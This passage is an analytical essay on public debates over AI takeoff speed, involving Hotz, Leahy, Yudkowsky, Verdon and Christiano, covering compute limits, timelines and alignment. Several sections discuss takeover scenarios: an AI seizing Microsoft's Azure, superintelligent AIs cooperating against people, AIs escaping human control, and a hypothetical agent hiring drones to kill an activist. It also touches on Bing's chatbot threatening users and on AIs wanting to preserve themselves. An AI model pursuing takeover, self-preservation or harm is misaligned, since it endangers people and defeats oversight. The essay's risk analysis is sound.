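### Where each man would stop

On the podcast Bankless, Leahy had proposed a temporary limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. Hotz said he partly agreed, because AI could become very dangerous at some point. But he thought Leahy's limit was far too low if it was anywhere near the computing power used to train OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. He thought models of that size might do the work of a fast freelancer, or perhaps eventually that of a genius such as the mathematician John von Neumann. A few extra geniuses did not frighten him, but he would be afraid when someone could do "a humanity's training run" in 24 hours,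 using as much computing as all of human civilisation had used in two million years.

By Hotz's own figures, that is very far off. *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, which he published under his online name (geohot, 2023), puts the thinking of all living humans at 160,000 zettaflops and the power of all the world's computers at 2 zettaflops. (A zettaflop is a thousand billion billion calculations a second.) To do one year of present humanity's thinking in a day, a machine would need 365 × 160,000, or about 58 million, zettaflops, which is 29 million times the power of all the world's computers. Hotz assumed that the world's computing power doubles every four years, so reaching that level would take about a century, and he had asked for two million years of thinking rather than one. The two men agreed that there should be a limit, but they were many orders of magnitude apart on where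 to put it.

Hotz and Leahy were closer on the kind of system that would worry them. Hotz wasn't frightened of language models, because he thought they rearrange the human writing they learn from. He would be more frightened of a system as capable as GPT-4 that had learned the way MuZero did. MuZero, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Leahy thought that GPT-4 alone had almost no chance of threatening humanity's existence, but that a MuZero-like system built on top of it would mean serious trouble. They agreed that people should stop if development reached that point.

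Developers have since moved some way towards it by training language models through trial and error on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. These models are still trained on human text first, and Hotz and Leahy never defined exactly what would count as crossing the line.

Leahy gave two reasons for a low limit. First, he said that if all of humanity might be at stake, the sensible default is to pause for a couple of years. Work could resume once researchers understood how intelligence grows with scale, or made a breakthrough in alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people want. Second, nobody knows how much intelligence present computers could support. He called the GPT models the dumbest possible way to build AI. He argued that a modern person in a workshop could build a far more dangerous weapon than a person from 10,000 years ago, with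 much the same brain. Leahy thought an AI smaller than a human brain might be able to outwit humanity if it had excellent scientific methods, perfect memory and no need for rest. Such an AI might need no more computing power than companies had already used to train GPT-3 or GPT-4.

Hotz objected that a pause would not bring the world's risk to zero, because nuclear weapons could destroy it at any time. He compared the argument to complaints about his driving device. If the device causes one accident but would have prevented five, people who mention only the one ignore the risk of ordinary driving. The comparison is fair up to a point, but road accidents, unlike nuclear wars, are common enough for statisticians to count. Neither man estimated how likely nuclear war was, or how much AI would reduce the danger.

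Hotz also doubted that present AI was so inefficient, saying, "Maybe we're losing 10 X, but we're not losing a million X." Chess programs beat people partly because they do nothing except play chess, and he thought a child who trained that relentlessly might beat the computer.

### Ten times or a million times

Much of the disagreement about speed depends on that factor. Hotz estimates that humans have about 80,000 times as much computing power as machines. Machines would need some 16 doublings to catch up, or about 65 years at one doubling every four years. This assumes that a machine needs as much computing power as a brain to do the same thinking. If better algorithms could get more out of the same chips, machines would catch up sooner.

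| How much better algorithms could make existing chips | Doublings still needed | Years at one doubling every four years |
|---|---|---|
| No better | 16.3 | 65 |
| 10 times | 13.0 | 52 |
| 1,000 times | 6.3 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 times | None | 0 |

Hotz's tenfold gain would bring the date forward by 13 years. A millionfold gain would make the machines stronger than all of humanity as soon as someone found the algorithm. The table compares all machines with all people, so it doesn't show when one AI could do what one person does, which would come much earlier. But it shows why Hotz could accept that better algorithms exist and still expect a gradual takeoff, while Leahy could not rule out a sudden one.

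The same factor decides whether Hotz's preferred regulation would work. He opposed a fixed limit on computing power but said he would support barring any organisation or single training run from using more than a certain share of the world's total, perhaps 20%. He was thinking of the "51% attack" in cryptocurrency, in which someone who controls most of a network's computing power can rewrite its records. His cap would let AI grow more powerful without limit, provided nobody gets too far ahead of the rest.

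Leahy thought this sensible if everyone had software of similar quality, but said the best laboratories had secret methods that open-source developers lacked. An organisation with a share s of the world's computing power and algorithms a times as good as everyone else's has more effective power than the rest of the world combined when a × s is greater than 1 − s. At a share of 20%, a must be more than 4, so a tenfold advantage, which Hotz thought quite possible, would be enough to defeat his cap. With a hundredfold advantage, 1% of the world's chips would be enough.

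Hotz's solution was openness, and he suggested that the law might force companies to publish their software. Leahy asked what he would do if the two of them discovered a powerful new algorithm in their basements. Hotz said he would post it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, because otherwise federal agents would come and take it. He thought this was safe because he didn't believe any algorithm would give a millionfold advantage, and a tenfold advantage would not shift the balance of power much.

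Leahy answered by multiplying several gains together. He supposed that the tenfold gain takes a system across the line between chimpanzee and human, so that one small computer can run a system as capable as John von Neumann. Its owners buy a thousand such computers, and the thousand von Neumanns make the software two to ten times more efficient again. The total gain is then between 10,000 and 100,000. Hotz did not dispute the calculation, and the conversation turned to what would happen when the agents broke down the door. Leahy's argument deserved more discussion, because it described how a series of modest gains could add up to the jump that Hotz considered impossible. Most of the total gain, however, comes from buying a thousand computers, which other people could also do if the algorithm were public.

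Later Hotz accepted that some AIs would seek power, but said that rivals would stop them just as other people stop him. He said an AI a hundred times smarter than anything else would take over all of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, but would fail if Azure had an equally powerful AI checking its security. By this reasoning, competition protects people only when no developer makes a sudden leap. Hotz was willing to release powerful AI to everyone because he didn't expect such a leap, which is good evidence that speed was a crux for him.

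Leahy's position depended on alignment. He wanted a limit on computing power even though he thought a hard takeoff unlikely, and he never suggested that he would drop this demand if takeoff were gradual. Near the end, he told Hotz that if someone could show him how to make an AI that cared about people, he would consider the problem solved and be ready to talk about accelerationism again. Speed mattered to him mainly because it limited the time available to solve alignment, which he thought a group of smart people might do if they had ten years.

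### "You don't need foom for doom"

Hotz planned to spend the second debate arguing against foom within ten years. In his first few minutes he accepted that an AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent machine could have any goals, which is more than Andreessen conceded. But he wanted extraordinary evidence for what he called the extraordinary claim that an AI on a server farm could suddenly become intelligent enough to kill everyone with microscopic robots.

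Yudkowsky replied that doom didn't require such a rate of progress, only a large enough gap in ability between AI and people, and he asked Hotz how large a gap would be enough. On this view, the rate matters less because it mainly determines when the gap becomes that large. If an AI starts level with people and its capability doubles every two years, it will be 32 times as capable after ten years, about a thousand times after 20 and about a million times after 40. Yudkowsky compared people to planets and the weaker AIs that might help them to moons. He expected stronger AIs to be like suns and to work together, so that people and weaker AIs combined could not match them.

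Hotz kept returning to timing. About 11 minutes in, he said timing mattered because it tells people when to shut AI down. Yudkowsky answered that nobody would know exactly when the dangerous AI was about to arrive. Hotz said that the economy grows all the time, which is mostly good, so people need to ask how fast is too fast. Yudkowsky asked what was growing, since he was happy for most things to grow but not weapons, viruses or computer chips. They agreed that AI would not follow a strictly hyperbolic curve, although Yudkowsky thought it might come close in practice.

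Yudkowsky no longer put much weight on AIs that rewrite their own source code. He told Hotz that people find the idea hard to believe and that his argument doesn't need it. This was a real change from his position in the 2008 debate with Hanson. He has written that AI systems gained general abilities from more computing power, without improving themselves and with much simpler designs than he had expected. He therefore found it more plausible that AI might stay for a while at an interesting level below superintelligence before any foom began, though he wasn't sure that this would help.

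Around the 40-minute mark, Hotz said that he and Yudkowsky agreed there would be no foom, and Yudkowsky denied it. Yudkowsky still expected AI to advance very quickly, but he said their disagreement did not depend on this, because the outcome would be the same without it. Hotz repeated his claim several more times. In his closing remarks he said again that they had both dismissed foom, and Yudkowsky corrected him again.

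Hotz argued as if refuting any one step in Yudkowsky's argument would show that people were safe, but Yudkowsky thought that several routes led to human extinction. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Yudkowsky gives a 60% chance to a sudden takeoff, and thinks AI would kill everyone in 95% of sudden takeoffs and 85% of gradual ones. His overall estimate of the risk is 91%. If he became certain that takeoff would be gradual, it would fall to 85%, and he would still want to stop AI. Hotz reasoned more like someone who puts the risk at 80% in a sudden takeoff and 2% in a gradual one. Becoming certain of a gradual takeoff would completely change that person's policy.

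A serious objection to the claim that doom does not need foom is that a gradual takeoff leaves room for trial and error. Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users in early 2023, and the company could rein it in because it was far too weak to resist. If companies can keep correcting their systems this way, no single release has to be perfect, and AI may have been through many rounds of correction by the time it is a thousand times as capable as people.

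Yudkowsky's defenders reply that people learn only from failures they survive. They argue that at some point there will be a first AI able to defeat everyone if its goals are wrong, and methods that worked on weaker systems will have to work on that one on the first try. A critic can answer that there may be no such AI if control passes gradually to many systems. But people might then lose control without noticing when it happened. Yudkowsky is right that a gradual takeoff could end in disaster, and his argument sets a limit on how long trial and error can continue. But practice before that point could still help, so the speed of takeoff could still affect the odds of disaster.

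### What people would do with the time

At about 43 minutes, Hotz said he cared about speed because time would allow people to solve alignment. Yudkowsky laughed and said that AI would not advance that slowly, and that he had seen the people working on alignment and they were not going to solve it.

His answer suggests that he might be more hopeful if progress gave people two centuries. But he thought alignment would take so much longer than any realistic takeoff that it made no difference whether people had two years or twenty. So speed was not a crux for him over the range that he and Hotz were considering, and they disagreed at least as much about the difficulty of alignment as about the pace of AI.

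Hotz's answer doesn't fit well with his other views. He had told Leahy that no weaker intelligence could control a stronger one, and that if alignment meant such control, he didn't believe it was possible. Later in the second debate, he told Yudkowsky that they probably lived in a universe where nobody could solve alignment. If nobody can solve it, extra time would not help.

The security writer Daniel Miessler gives a better version of Hotz's case in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate* (2023). He takes Hotz's main point to be that if AI improves slowly enough, people will have AIs of their own and can use them to respond and defend themselves. This is consistent with what Hotz said about Azure. In this version, slow progress gives people time to keep up with one another, and nobody has to solve alignment.

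Miessler thought Hotz was wrong about the pace. He pointed out that OpenAI had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in a few years and that companies were spending tens of billions of dollars trying to build superintelligence. These facts show that progress was fast, but not that it would speed up.

Miessler's own hope also depended on a takeoff that gives warning. He imagined someone telling an AI agent to kill a political activist in London. The agent hires a swarm of drones on the dark web for $38,000, and dozens of similar attacks follow around the world within two days. Police forces everywhere react, and lawmakers pass strict new laws by the following Monday. He welcomed this prospect because such visible early disasters would give people a chance to act before the worst one. Hotz also saw value in a gradual takeoff, but he wanted people to use the time to spread AI more widely, while Miessler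 wanted them to restrict it. Hanson had similarly hoped that insurers would respond to early harms by slowing development.

Some of the confusion came from the word "timing", which Hotz used for two different things. He meant timelines when he said that politicians would want to know whether superintelligence was one year, ten years or a thousand years away. He said it would not arrive within ten years, though AIs might surpass humans at every task in that time, including AI design and manipulation, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took fifty. Yudkowsky asked how he knew. Hotz admitted that prediction is hard but said he had correctly forecast in 2015 that there would be no self-driving cars for ten years. However, Waymo was already carrying passengers in cars with no driver.

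One viewer, writing in *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, agreed with Hotz that timelines matter but accused him of an appeal to ignorance, because he seemed to argue that since nobody knows the date, it must be decades away. The viewer also thought that the debaters had "glossed over" foom too quickly and that Yudkowsky was wrong to treat it as a point without disagreement. Miessler complained more broadly that the two men never isolated a disagreement, heard the rebuttal and decided whether they had settled it before moving on.

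These criticisms are fair, though Yudkowsky did say that he still disagreed about foom. He could reasonably say that it was not a crux for him, but it was one for Hotz, and evidence that a sudden takeoff was likely might have changed Hotz's mind. By setting the subject aside, Yudkowsky gave up his best chance of persuading Hotz and relied instead on a more general argument that Hotz never accepted.

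### Doubling every two years

geohot gave his forecast of speed in more detail the next day. He expected thinking machines to rise in a "slow and predictable" way, as machines that replaced muscle had done. The human population has never doubled in less than about 35 years, he wrote, whereas the world's computing power doubles in about four, so machines multiply roughly ten times as fast as people. He took the world economy to double every 23 years. If machines gradually take over its work and double ten times faster, it will double about every two. He thought that sounded "awesome", though he would find doubling every day scary.

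An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year and is 32 times as large after a decade. That growth rate is more than twice the 19% a year in Christiano's test, but he would still call the takeoff slow if output never doubled within a single year. Hotz and Christiano could therefore agree almost exactly on a forecast that most people would consider an upheaval.

Hotz's calculation is flawed because he compared machines with the human population and then applied the result to the economy. If machines do all the work and their computing power doubles every four years, output should also double about every four years, not every two, which would make his forecast more reassuring. But he also assumed that the doubling time stays the same, while a sudden takeoff is one in which it shrinks. And his four-year figure covers all the world's computers, most of which have nothing to do with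 AI. By Aschenbrenner's measure, the computing power in the largest AI training runs was doubling about every seven months. That trend can't continue indefinitely, because companies achieved it partly by spending more and taking a larger share of the world's chips, but it is more relevant to the strongest systems.

Yudkowsky had already objected to comparisons of total computing power, arguing that people are bad at combining their thinking. He and Hotz discussed the 1999 match in which world chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a crowd of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz thought the crowd would have won easily with more practice. Yudkowsky said that no group of humans could beat Stockfish 15, a modern chess program, however long they practised. If he is right, an AI could outmatch humanity long before machines have as much computing power as everyone alive.

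### Whether the AIs would join forces

Looking back on the debate, Hotz thought the crux was what kind of systems AIs would be, rather than speed. The question was whether they would resemble formal systems, programs whose behaviour can be proved mathematically, or "inscrutable weight matrices", the huge tables of numbers inside present AI models that nobody can read. He expected AIs to stay inscrutable forever and thought this was good, because AIs that cannot prove things about one another cannot form a reliable alliance against people.

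Hotz and Yudkowsky argued over the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If they play only once, neither can punish the other later for defecting. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate. Hotz was 99% sure that two complex systems with limited time could not.

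Researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, had shown that certain simple programs can cooperate if each can read the other's source code and prove what it will do. Hotz replied that no practical AI could prove such things about another, and that the last thing a negotiator wants to do is hand over its source code. An AI could avoid this by sending a simple, readable program to negotiate for it. But someone would still have to enforce the bargain, and it is not obvious who would do this for AIs that had escaped human control.

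How much takeoff speed matters depends partly on whether AIs would cooperate with each other. Hotz's plan for a gradual takeoff was for people to have AIs that protect them from other AIs. If the AIs all joined forces, the protectors would change sides, so having more time to acquire them would not make people safer. His plan therefore needed both gradual progress and rivalry between AIs. This may be why, near the end of the debate, he called cooperation the whole crux.

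Rivalry among AIs might not protect people either. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* argues that AIs could negotiate better than humans without perfectly reliable pacts, and that AIs that fight each other need not be friendly to people. Hotz had suggested that AIs would go after easier resources first, such as Jupiter, and build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun, before they bothered with him. Patel asked why they wouldn't kill him afterwards. Hotz said it would take a long time and was a problem for future generations, and Yudkowsky said that exponential growth doesn't work that way.

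The numbers support Yudkowsky here. The Sun gives out about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, a gap of about 44 doublings. At Hotz's preferred rate of one doubling every two years, the AIs would be using all of the Sun's power in 88 years, within the lifetime of many children born today. At one doubling a month, it would take less than four years.

### Who should hold the power

Yudkowsky wanted an international body to control AI chips and told Hotz he would take whatever restrictions he could get. They agreed that such a body sounded terrifying, but Yudkowsky thought the alternative was extinction.

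Hotz explained his objection to Leahy with a story about a chicken farm. The farmer, "chicken man", rules the chickens because he is more intelligent, not because he is bigger, since another farmer rules cows, which are bigger than people. Hotz feared that a government or a few companies would have a superintelligence and he would not, which would make him the chicken. He was not afraid of living among superintelligences. Leahy also feared small groups seizing power, but he thought alignment was more urgent, because until someone solved it nobody would have a superintelligence that obeyed them. He was also more hopeful about politics than Hotz. He described coordination as a technology that people can improve, and thought it remarkable that modern people live together as peacefully as they do.

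Leahy tested how far Hotz would go by asking him to imagine a universe-destroying weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen. Hotz said that everyone in such a world was dead no matter what, that only an unbelievable degree of tyranny could prevent it, and that he would rather die. Leahy thought that large numbers of people could avoid tyranny and still agree not to build the weapon.

This limits how much a different forecast would have changed Hotz's policy. If he had come to expect a sudden takeoff, he would have had to give up his claim that publishing powerful algorithms is safe, and he had already agreed that some systems would justify stopping. But he would probably still have refused to put a world authority in charge of AI, because he objected to living under that kind of power regardless of how quickly AI improved.

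Hotz also did not think that a gradual takeoff would necessarily end well. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, he said that the most obvious way for humanity to end was wireheading, in which people stimulate their own pleasure until they care about nothing else. He pictured everyone staring at an endless TikTok feed. He told Yudkowsky much the same thing, that his real fear was AI giving people everything they had ever wanted. He told Leahy that this would be worse than a war that killed everyone, and that a world government was much more likely to bring it about than e/acc supporters, many of whom would rather leave the planet in spaceships.

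## Guillaume Verdon against Connor Leahy, February 2024

Six months after debating Hotz, Leahy debated Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism. Tim Scarfe's podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk, released the recording on 3 February 2024. Weeks earlier, Verdon had told Fridman that he doubted a fast takeoff. Leahy, by contrast, thought a modest increase in scale might take AI from chimpanzee level to human level. They came close to discussing this disagreement only in the last few minutes, and even then they argued about when people should act rather than how fast AI would improve.

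### How they spent the time

MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) lists the recording's chapters and their starting times. The debate lasted about two hours and 38 minutes, excluding the introduction and closing remarks.

| Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Banning technologies, including leaded petrol | 24 |
| False vacuum collapse, dangerous aliens, tolerance for risk | 10 |
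| Growth, value, morality, "is" and "ought" | 38 |
| AI in general, war and global competition | 9 |
| F-16 blueprints, attack against defence | 18 |
| What Leahy would do, institutions, regulation | 49 |
| Existential risks and planning for the future | 9 |

None of the chapter titles refers to takeoff, speed or timelines, although the movement's leaders had argued about these before. In September 2023 the AI safety advocate Liron Shapira debated Verdon, bayeslord and others in a live audio discussion on X. Shapira (2025) published the recording as *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army*, and its first chapter is "Litigating FOOM". Bayeslord joined an hour later, in a chapter called "Why Speed Doesn't Matter", and Verdon nine minutes after him. A few days after the debate with Leahy, Verdon spent four and a half minutes on foom in an interview with Bankless, whose chapter list spells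 it "Fume".

Leahy began by asking whether society should ban any technology. They spent a quarter of an hour on this, and Verdon eventually accepted that some bans might be right. Leahy later explained on Twitter that he asks such questions to find out whether an opponent accepts that X would lead to Y before they argue about whether X is true. Using open-source AI as an example, he said that arguing about whether an AGI is dangerous wastes time if the other person would publish its code even if they believed it was dangerous.

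Hypothetical scenarios are a good way to find a crux, but they took up most of the debate. Leahy asked what people should do if someone discovered how to trigger false vacuum collapse. Some physicists think the universe may not be in its lowest energy state, and that a bubble of lower-energy space would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Verdon responded with a scenario in which humanity faces dangerous aliens, presumably to argue that a civilisation can also die because it developed too slowly.

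They also disagreed about why anything matters. Verdon asked Leahy why he valued friendship and suggested that evolution had built the preference into people. Leahy answered that Verdon was confusing "is" with "ought". Evolution may well explain why people value friendship, but that doesn't settle whether they are right to. Leahy also asked whether someone should publish the blueprints for the F-16 fighter jet, and then whether someone should publish an AI capable of designing one.

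### The dice, and "far too early"

Leahy stated his main argument about risk more than two and a half hours into the debate. He argued that a civilisation that keeps rolling dice, without ever planning to stop or to remove the bad faces, "eventually" rolls death. He said he wasn't claiming to know which system would fail or on what date.

If each roll has the same probability p of destroying everyone, the chance of surviving n rolls is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. At a risk of 1% per roll, the chance of survival falls to a half after 69 rolls. But if people make each roll safer than the one before, the total risk can stay limited. For example, if the first roll carries a 10% risk and each later roll carries half the risk of the last, the chance of surviving any number of rolls stays above about 81%. Leahy's argument therefore depends on his condition that the bad faces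 are never removed.

Leahy's argument doesn't require a sudden takeoff. Elsewhere in the debate, he said that a reckless civilisation might do well for a hundred or even a thousand years before an accident destroyed it. He was concerned with how people manage powerful technology in general, and he thought present institutions couldn't handle it. He told Verdon that AGI was merely the most pressing example and that fifty years earlier he would have worried about nuclear weapons.

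Speed still determines how long people have to improve the odds. Those 69 rolls take 690 years at one roll a decade, in which time a civilisation could rebuild its institutions several times, but less than six years at one roll a month.

Verdon agreed with the call for better institutions but said it was "far too early", according to a viewer who published notes while watching. Leahy asked when the right time would be and how anyone would know. Verdon answered only that he didn't think it was now. Leahy shouted that Verdon didn't have a plan, and the conversation moved on to rocket trajectories and Neanderthals. The chapter lasts nine minutes.

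### What "too early" takes for granted

Someone who says it is too early to act on a danger is implicitly making a forecast about speed. They expect a warning sign to appear with enough time left to respond. Waiting is safe only if the time between the warning and the point at which nobody can stop the AI is longer than the time people need to respond.

Suppose AI gives an unmistakable warning when it has a thirty-second of the capability that would make it unstoppable, which leaves five doublings to go. The European Union's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024, so R is roughly three years. If capability doubles once a year, W is five years, and a similar law would arrive in time. If it doubles every four months, W is 20 months, and the law would come into force well over a year too late. A company could switch off its own system much faster, but it would have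 to recognise the warning and be willing to lose the business.

Verdon's "too early" is therefore reasonable if AI progresses gradually and reckless if it doesn't. He had given Fridman his reasons for doubting a fast takeoff, but the notes on this exchange don't show him giving Leahy any of them. Leahy asked for a date, though his own method called for asking what Verdon would do if takeoff were sudden.

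Verdon's policy can be safe only if takeoff is gradual, but a gradual takeoff isn't enough, because people may waste the time it gives them to act. This happened with leaded petrol, which the two men had discussed for eight minutes. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Scientists had decades to measure the slowly growing harm, but the companies that sold the additive spent much of that time denying the danger. People survived the delay because lead harms them without killing everyone.

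The same viewer came close to identifying the hidden premise. They felt somewhat nearer to the accelerationists in practice, since they thought AI might one day threaten humanity but was nowhere near that point. They considered "When do we know?" one of the worst arguments in the debate, saying they didn't know when to stop AI any more than they knew when to stop overpopulation on Mars, and that people would reassess as they went along. But unlike Verdon, the viewer named a sign. If an AI trained to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft hacked the computer it was running on, it would be time to slow down and work out what had happened.

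One of Leahy's defenders replied that there are "no do-overs", borrowing Nick Bostrom's image of invention as drawing marbles from an urn, in which a black marble is an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. The defender argued that if people draw that marble before they are ready, everyone dies, so they can't wait to learn from a disaster. The defender also rejected the comparison with Mars, arguing that if astronomers gave a comet a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in 100 years, it wouldn't be sensible to wait until it was about to land. Someone else thought a better comparison was sending the whole population to Mars now and promising to sort out the oxygen on arrival.

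The viewer answered that Leahy had assumed his conclusion. As the viewer understood him, Leahy thought AI would progress so quickly that people had to slow down now because they would not get the chance later. The viewer expected capabilities to grow gradually, leaving "plenty of time to stop", and said the two men should have debated this point.

The diagnosis is right about the exchange over "too early", but less so about the dice argument, which Leahy had deliberately made independent of any particular rate. It also applies to both men, since Verdon had assumed slow progress and Leahy fast progress. The defender's reply relied on the beliefs that dangerous AI was probably decades away or less and that people had perhaps a 10% chance of surviving by default. This did not resolve the matter, because someone could accept both and still expect several years of obvious warning before a catastrophe.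 The defender's next comment was mostly about what the debate had really been about, and did not address speed.

"No do-overs" is the same point that Yudkowsky's defenders make. It leaves the same room for learning from the failures of weaker systems, and releasing AI in stages depends on such learning. Another commenter defended Verdon more simply, arguing that technology since the Industrial Revolution has done more good than harm and that nobody has yet drawn a black marble. This is fair evidence about ordinary technologies but weak evidence about black marbles, because anyone who had drawn one would not have survived to report it.

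### Whether they really disagreed about growth or power

Many viewers thought the two men disagreed about values. On this reading, Verdon considers growth good in itself, and Leahy adds that it is not good if it kills everyone. A forecast of takeoff speed would then make no difference, because someone who wanted growth regardless of the consequences would accelerate whether takeoff was sudden or gradual.

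Leahy pressed this point about an hour and a half in by asking whether effective accelerationists should want to collapse the false vacuum, since it would release so much energy. The viewer who took notes considered the question blatant bad faith. A commenter who thought Leahy had debated badly defended it, because Verdon bases his philosophy on physics, particularly the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In its simplest form, the theorem states that a process that produces an amount of entropy σ (measured in natural units) is e^σ times as likely as the same process in reverse. The formula has no exceptions built in, so a philosophy that took its goals directly from it couldn't have any either. Others replied that Verdon values free energy, the energy available to do work, and that nobody could get work out of a collapsing universe.

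Verdon's answers suggest that growth is not all he wants. He conceded that it might be right to ban some technologies, and he briefly accepted that growth was not his only ultimate value. He also objected that it was "too early" for restrictions, whereas someone who wanted growth regardless of the consequences would oppose them at any time.

The concentration of power is a stronger rival explanation. The chapter on institutions and regulation is the longest in the debate at 36 minutes, and the podcast's summary lists over-legislation and centralised control as Verdon's main worries. He returned to them in a later debate, *a16z crypto's Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, with the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin also calls himself an accelerationist but wants to go more carefully, to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. Although he shares Verdon's fear of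 central power, the two still spent eight minutes on whether anyone should slow AI down. So distrust of central power does not by itself determine a person's view on pace.

Verdon's fear of central power explains why he dislikes a world authority over AI, but not why he thought institutions should improve later rather than now. If a regulator would abuse its power now, it would also do so in ten years, so this fear is a reason never to create one. He may oppose central control on principle and also think other reforms are premature, in which case takeoff speed matters only to his view on the other reforms.

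### The modest claims and the sweeping ones

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the movement who took detailed notes on the debate, thought Verdon kept changing which position he was defending. Verdon would make a reasonable claim, then a much stronger one that Mowshowitz considered false, and then return to the first, sometimes several times. He would also use phrases such as "all we are saying is" a few minutes after asking for far more. Philosophers call this tactic motte and bailey. Each debater accused the other of something similar, which they called "bait and switch".

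Mowshowitz distinguished three versions of Verdon. The reasonable one accepted much of what Leahy believed, and Mowshowitz thought he could work with that version. The second mixed those views with exaggerations and physics metaphors. The third, a combative character on Twitter, stayed away from the debate but reappeared soon afterwards and treated one of Leahy's remarks as a threat of violence. Mowshowitz thought Leahy had phrased the remark badly but was only making the ordinary point that laws depend on force. He found that he, Leahy and the reasonable Verdon had remarkably similar ideas of how the world works, with a few differences that led to opposite decisions.

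Whether takeoff speed is a crux depends on which position Verdon holds. Evidence of a sudden takeoff should change his mind if he thinks institutions should prepare but that it is too early, but not if he thinks civilisation must always accelerate.

Verdon gave some support to Mowshowitz's reading in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold. He said he had created Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". He thought that social media pushed every opinion towards one of two extremes and that AI safety was the only ideology in the Bay Area, so he took the opposite extreme to balance it, even if his own views lay somewhere in between. His sweeping claims were thus partly meant to move public opinion and are poor evidence of what he would do if a forecast changed.

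He also told Hsu that his views had evolved. He had once wanted no central control, but now thought some balance was necessary, perhaps a single broad setting like the Federal Reserve's interest rate. "For now", though, he thought it best to have no regulation until people understood how the technology really works. This repeats the "far too early" position more than two years later. It does answer Leahy's "when?", but people could not easily check whether that condition had been met.

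In 2023 Leahy had told Hotz that he wanted to pause until researchers understood how intelligence grows with scale. Verdon and Leahy are waiting for much the same knowledge but disagree about what to do in the meantime. Verdon's choice is safer if AI improves slowly enough for understanding to catch up, and otherwise Leahy's is. Leahy has since stopped running Conjecture and become US director of the campaign group ControlAI, where, according to the podcast Modern CTO, he is working on legislation.

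Verdon did give Hsu one example of a change that might make AI more dangerous. He said present systems start up, read some notes, do a little work and shut down, so they have hardly any interest in their own survival. If that changed, they might want to preserve themselves. He argued that a movement threatening to unplug the machines would then provoke the war it feared, and that people should instead look for ways to align the interests of both sides.

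## Pessimists who expect gradual progress: Paul Christiano and others

Connor Leahy wanted limits on AI although he thought a hard takeoff unlikely, but he never argued at length that takeoff would be gradual. Paul Christiano did. He wrote the standard case against a sudden jump and is still frightened of AI, so people can fear AI without expecting such a jump. He led early work at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback, then founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

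### Why slightly worse systems come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build one that is a little less intelligent. He also argued that this earlier AI would change the world almost as much, including its effects on economic growth and military power.

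The third step is that competition for profit should make AI's effects arrive earlier and more smoothly than they would if one team suddenly built an AI able to take over the world. If a company could raise enough money to train such an AI, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. With many companies looking for such opportunities, few will go unused for long.

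Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. He imagined AI making the whole field of AI research move twice as fast. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the last, the takeoff that Christiano calls gradual could end in an explosion a year after AI first doubled the speed of research. It is gradual because of the period before that, when poor coding assistants give way to slightly better ones and everyone can watch.

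He also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. Governments could create this situation by restricting AI for some years and then lifting the restriction all at once. Accelerationists could reasonably cite this against a temporary ban, although Christiano was not making that argument.

### Yudkowsky's replies

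Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano in a group chat. They agreed that every invention has precursors, but Yudkowsky denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He asked where to find the earlier company that had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, or the cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's design a year before Bitcoin and a tenth of its transactions.

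His main example was the step from chimpanzees to humans, which Leahy later used in his debate with Hotz. Christiano had already answered it. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has never had a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers want useful systems, so they will constantly look for such changes.

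Yudkowsky replied that the example is still evidence of what is possible. Evolution adds few genes at a time, so a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must have been enough to produce a mind that can master almost any subject. Nobody can rule out a similar small change in AI. This is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether the first system with that change would be powerful. Christiano thought it would be weak, because developers would reach general ability as early as they could, while their systems were still worse than people in most ways.

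Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in the same way about thresholds. Yudkowsky thought that an AI, like a nuclear pile, might cross a line beyond which its improvements feed on themselves. Christiano answered that if some AI could foom in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, and "that would have been the one to foom".

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaZero soon surpassed it. Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra (who worked on AI forecasting at Open Philanthropy) later argued about how far these programs had departed from the trend. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate in roughly five years. He first called this five years ahead of schedule, then corrected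 himself to about ten.

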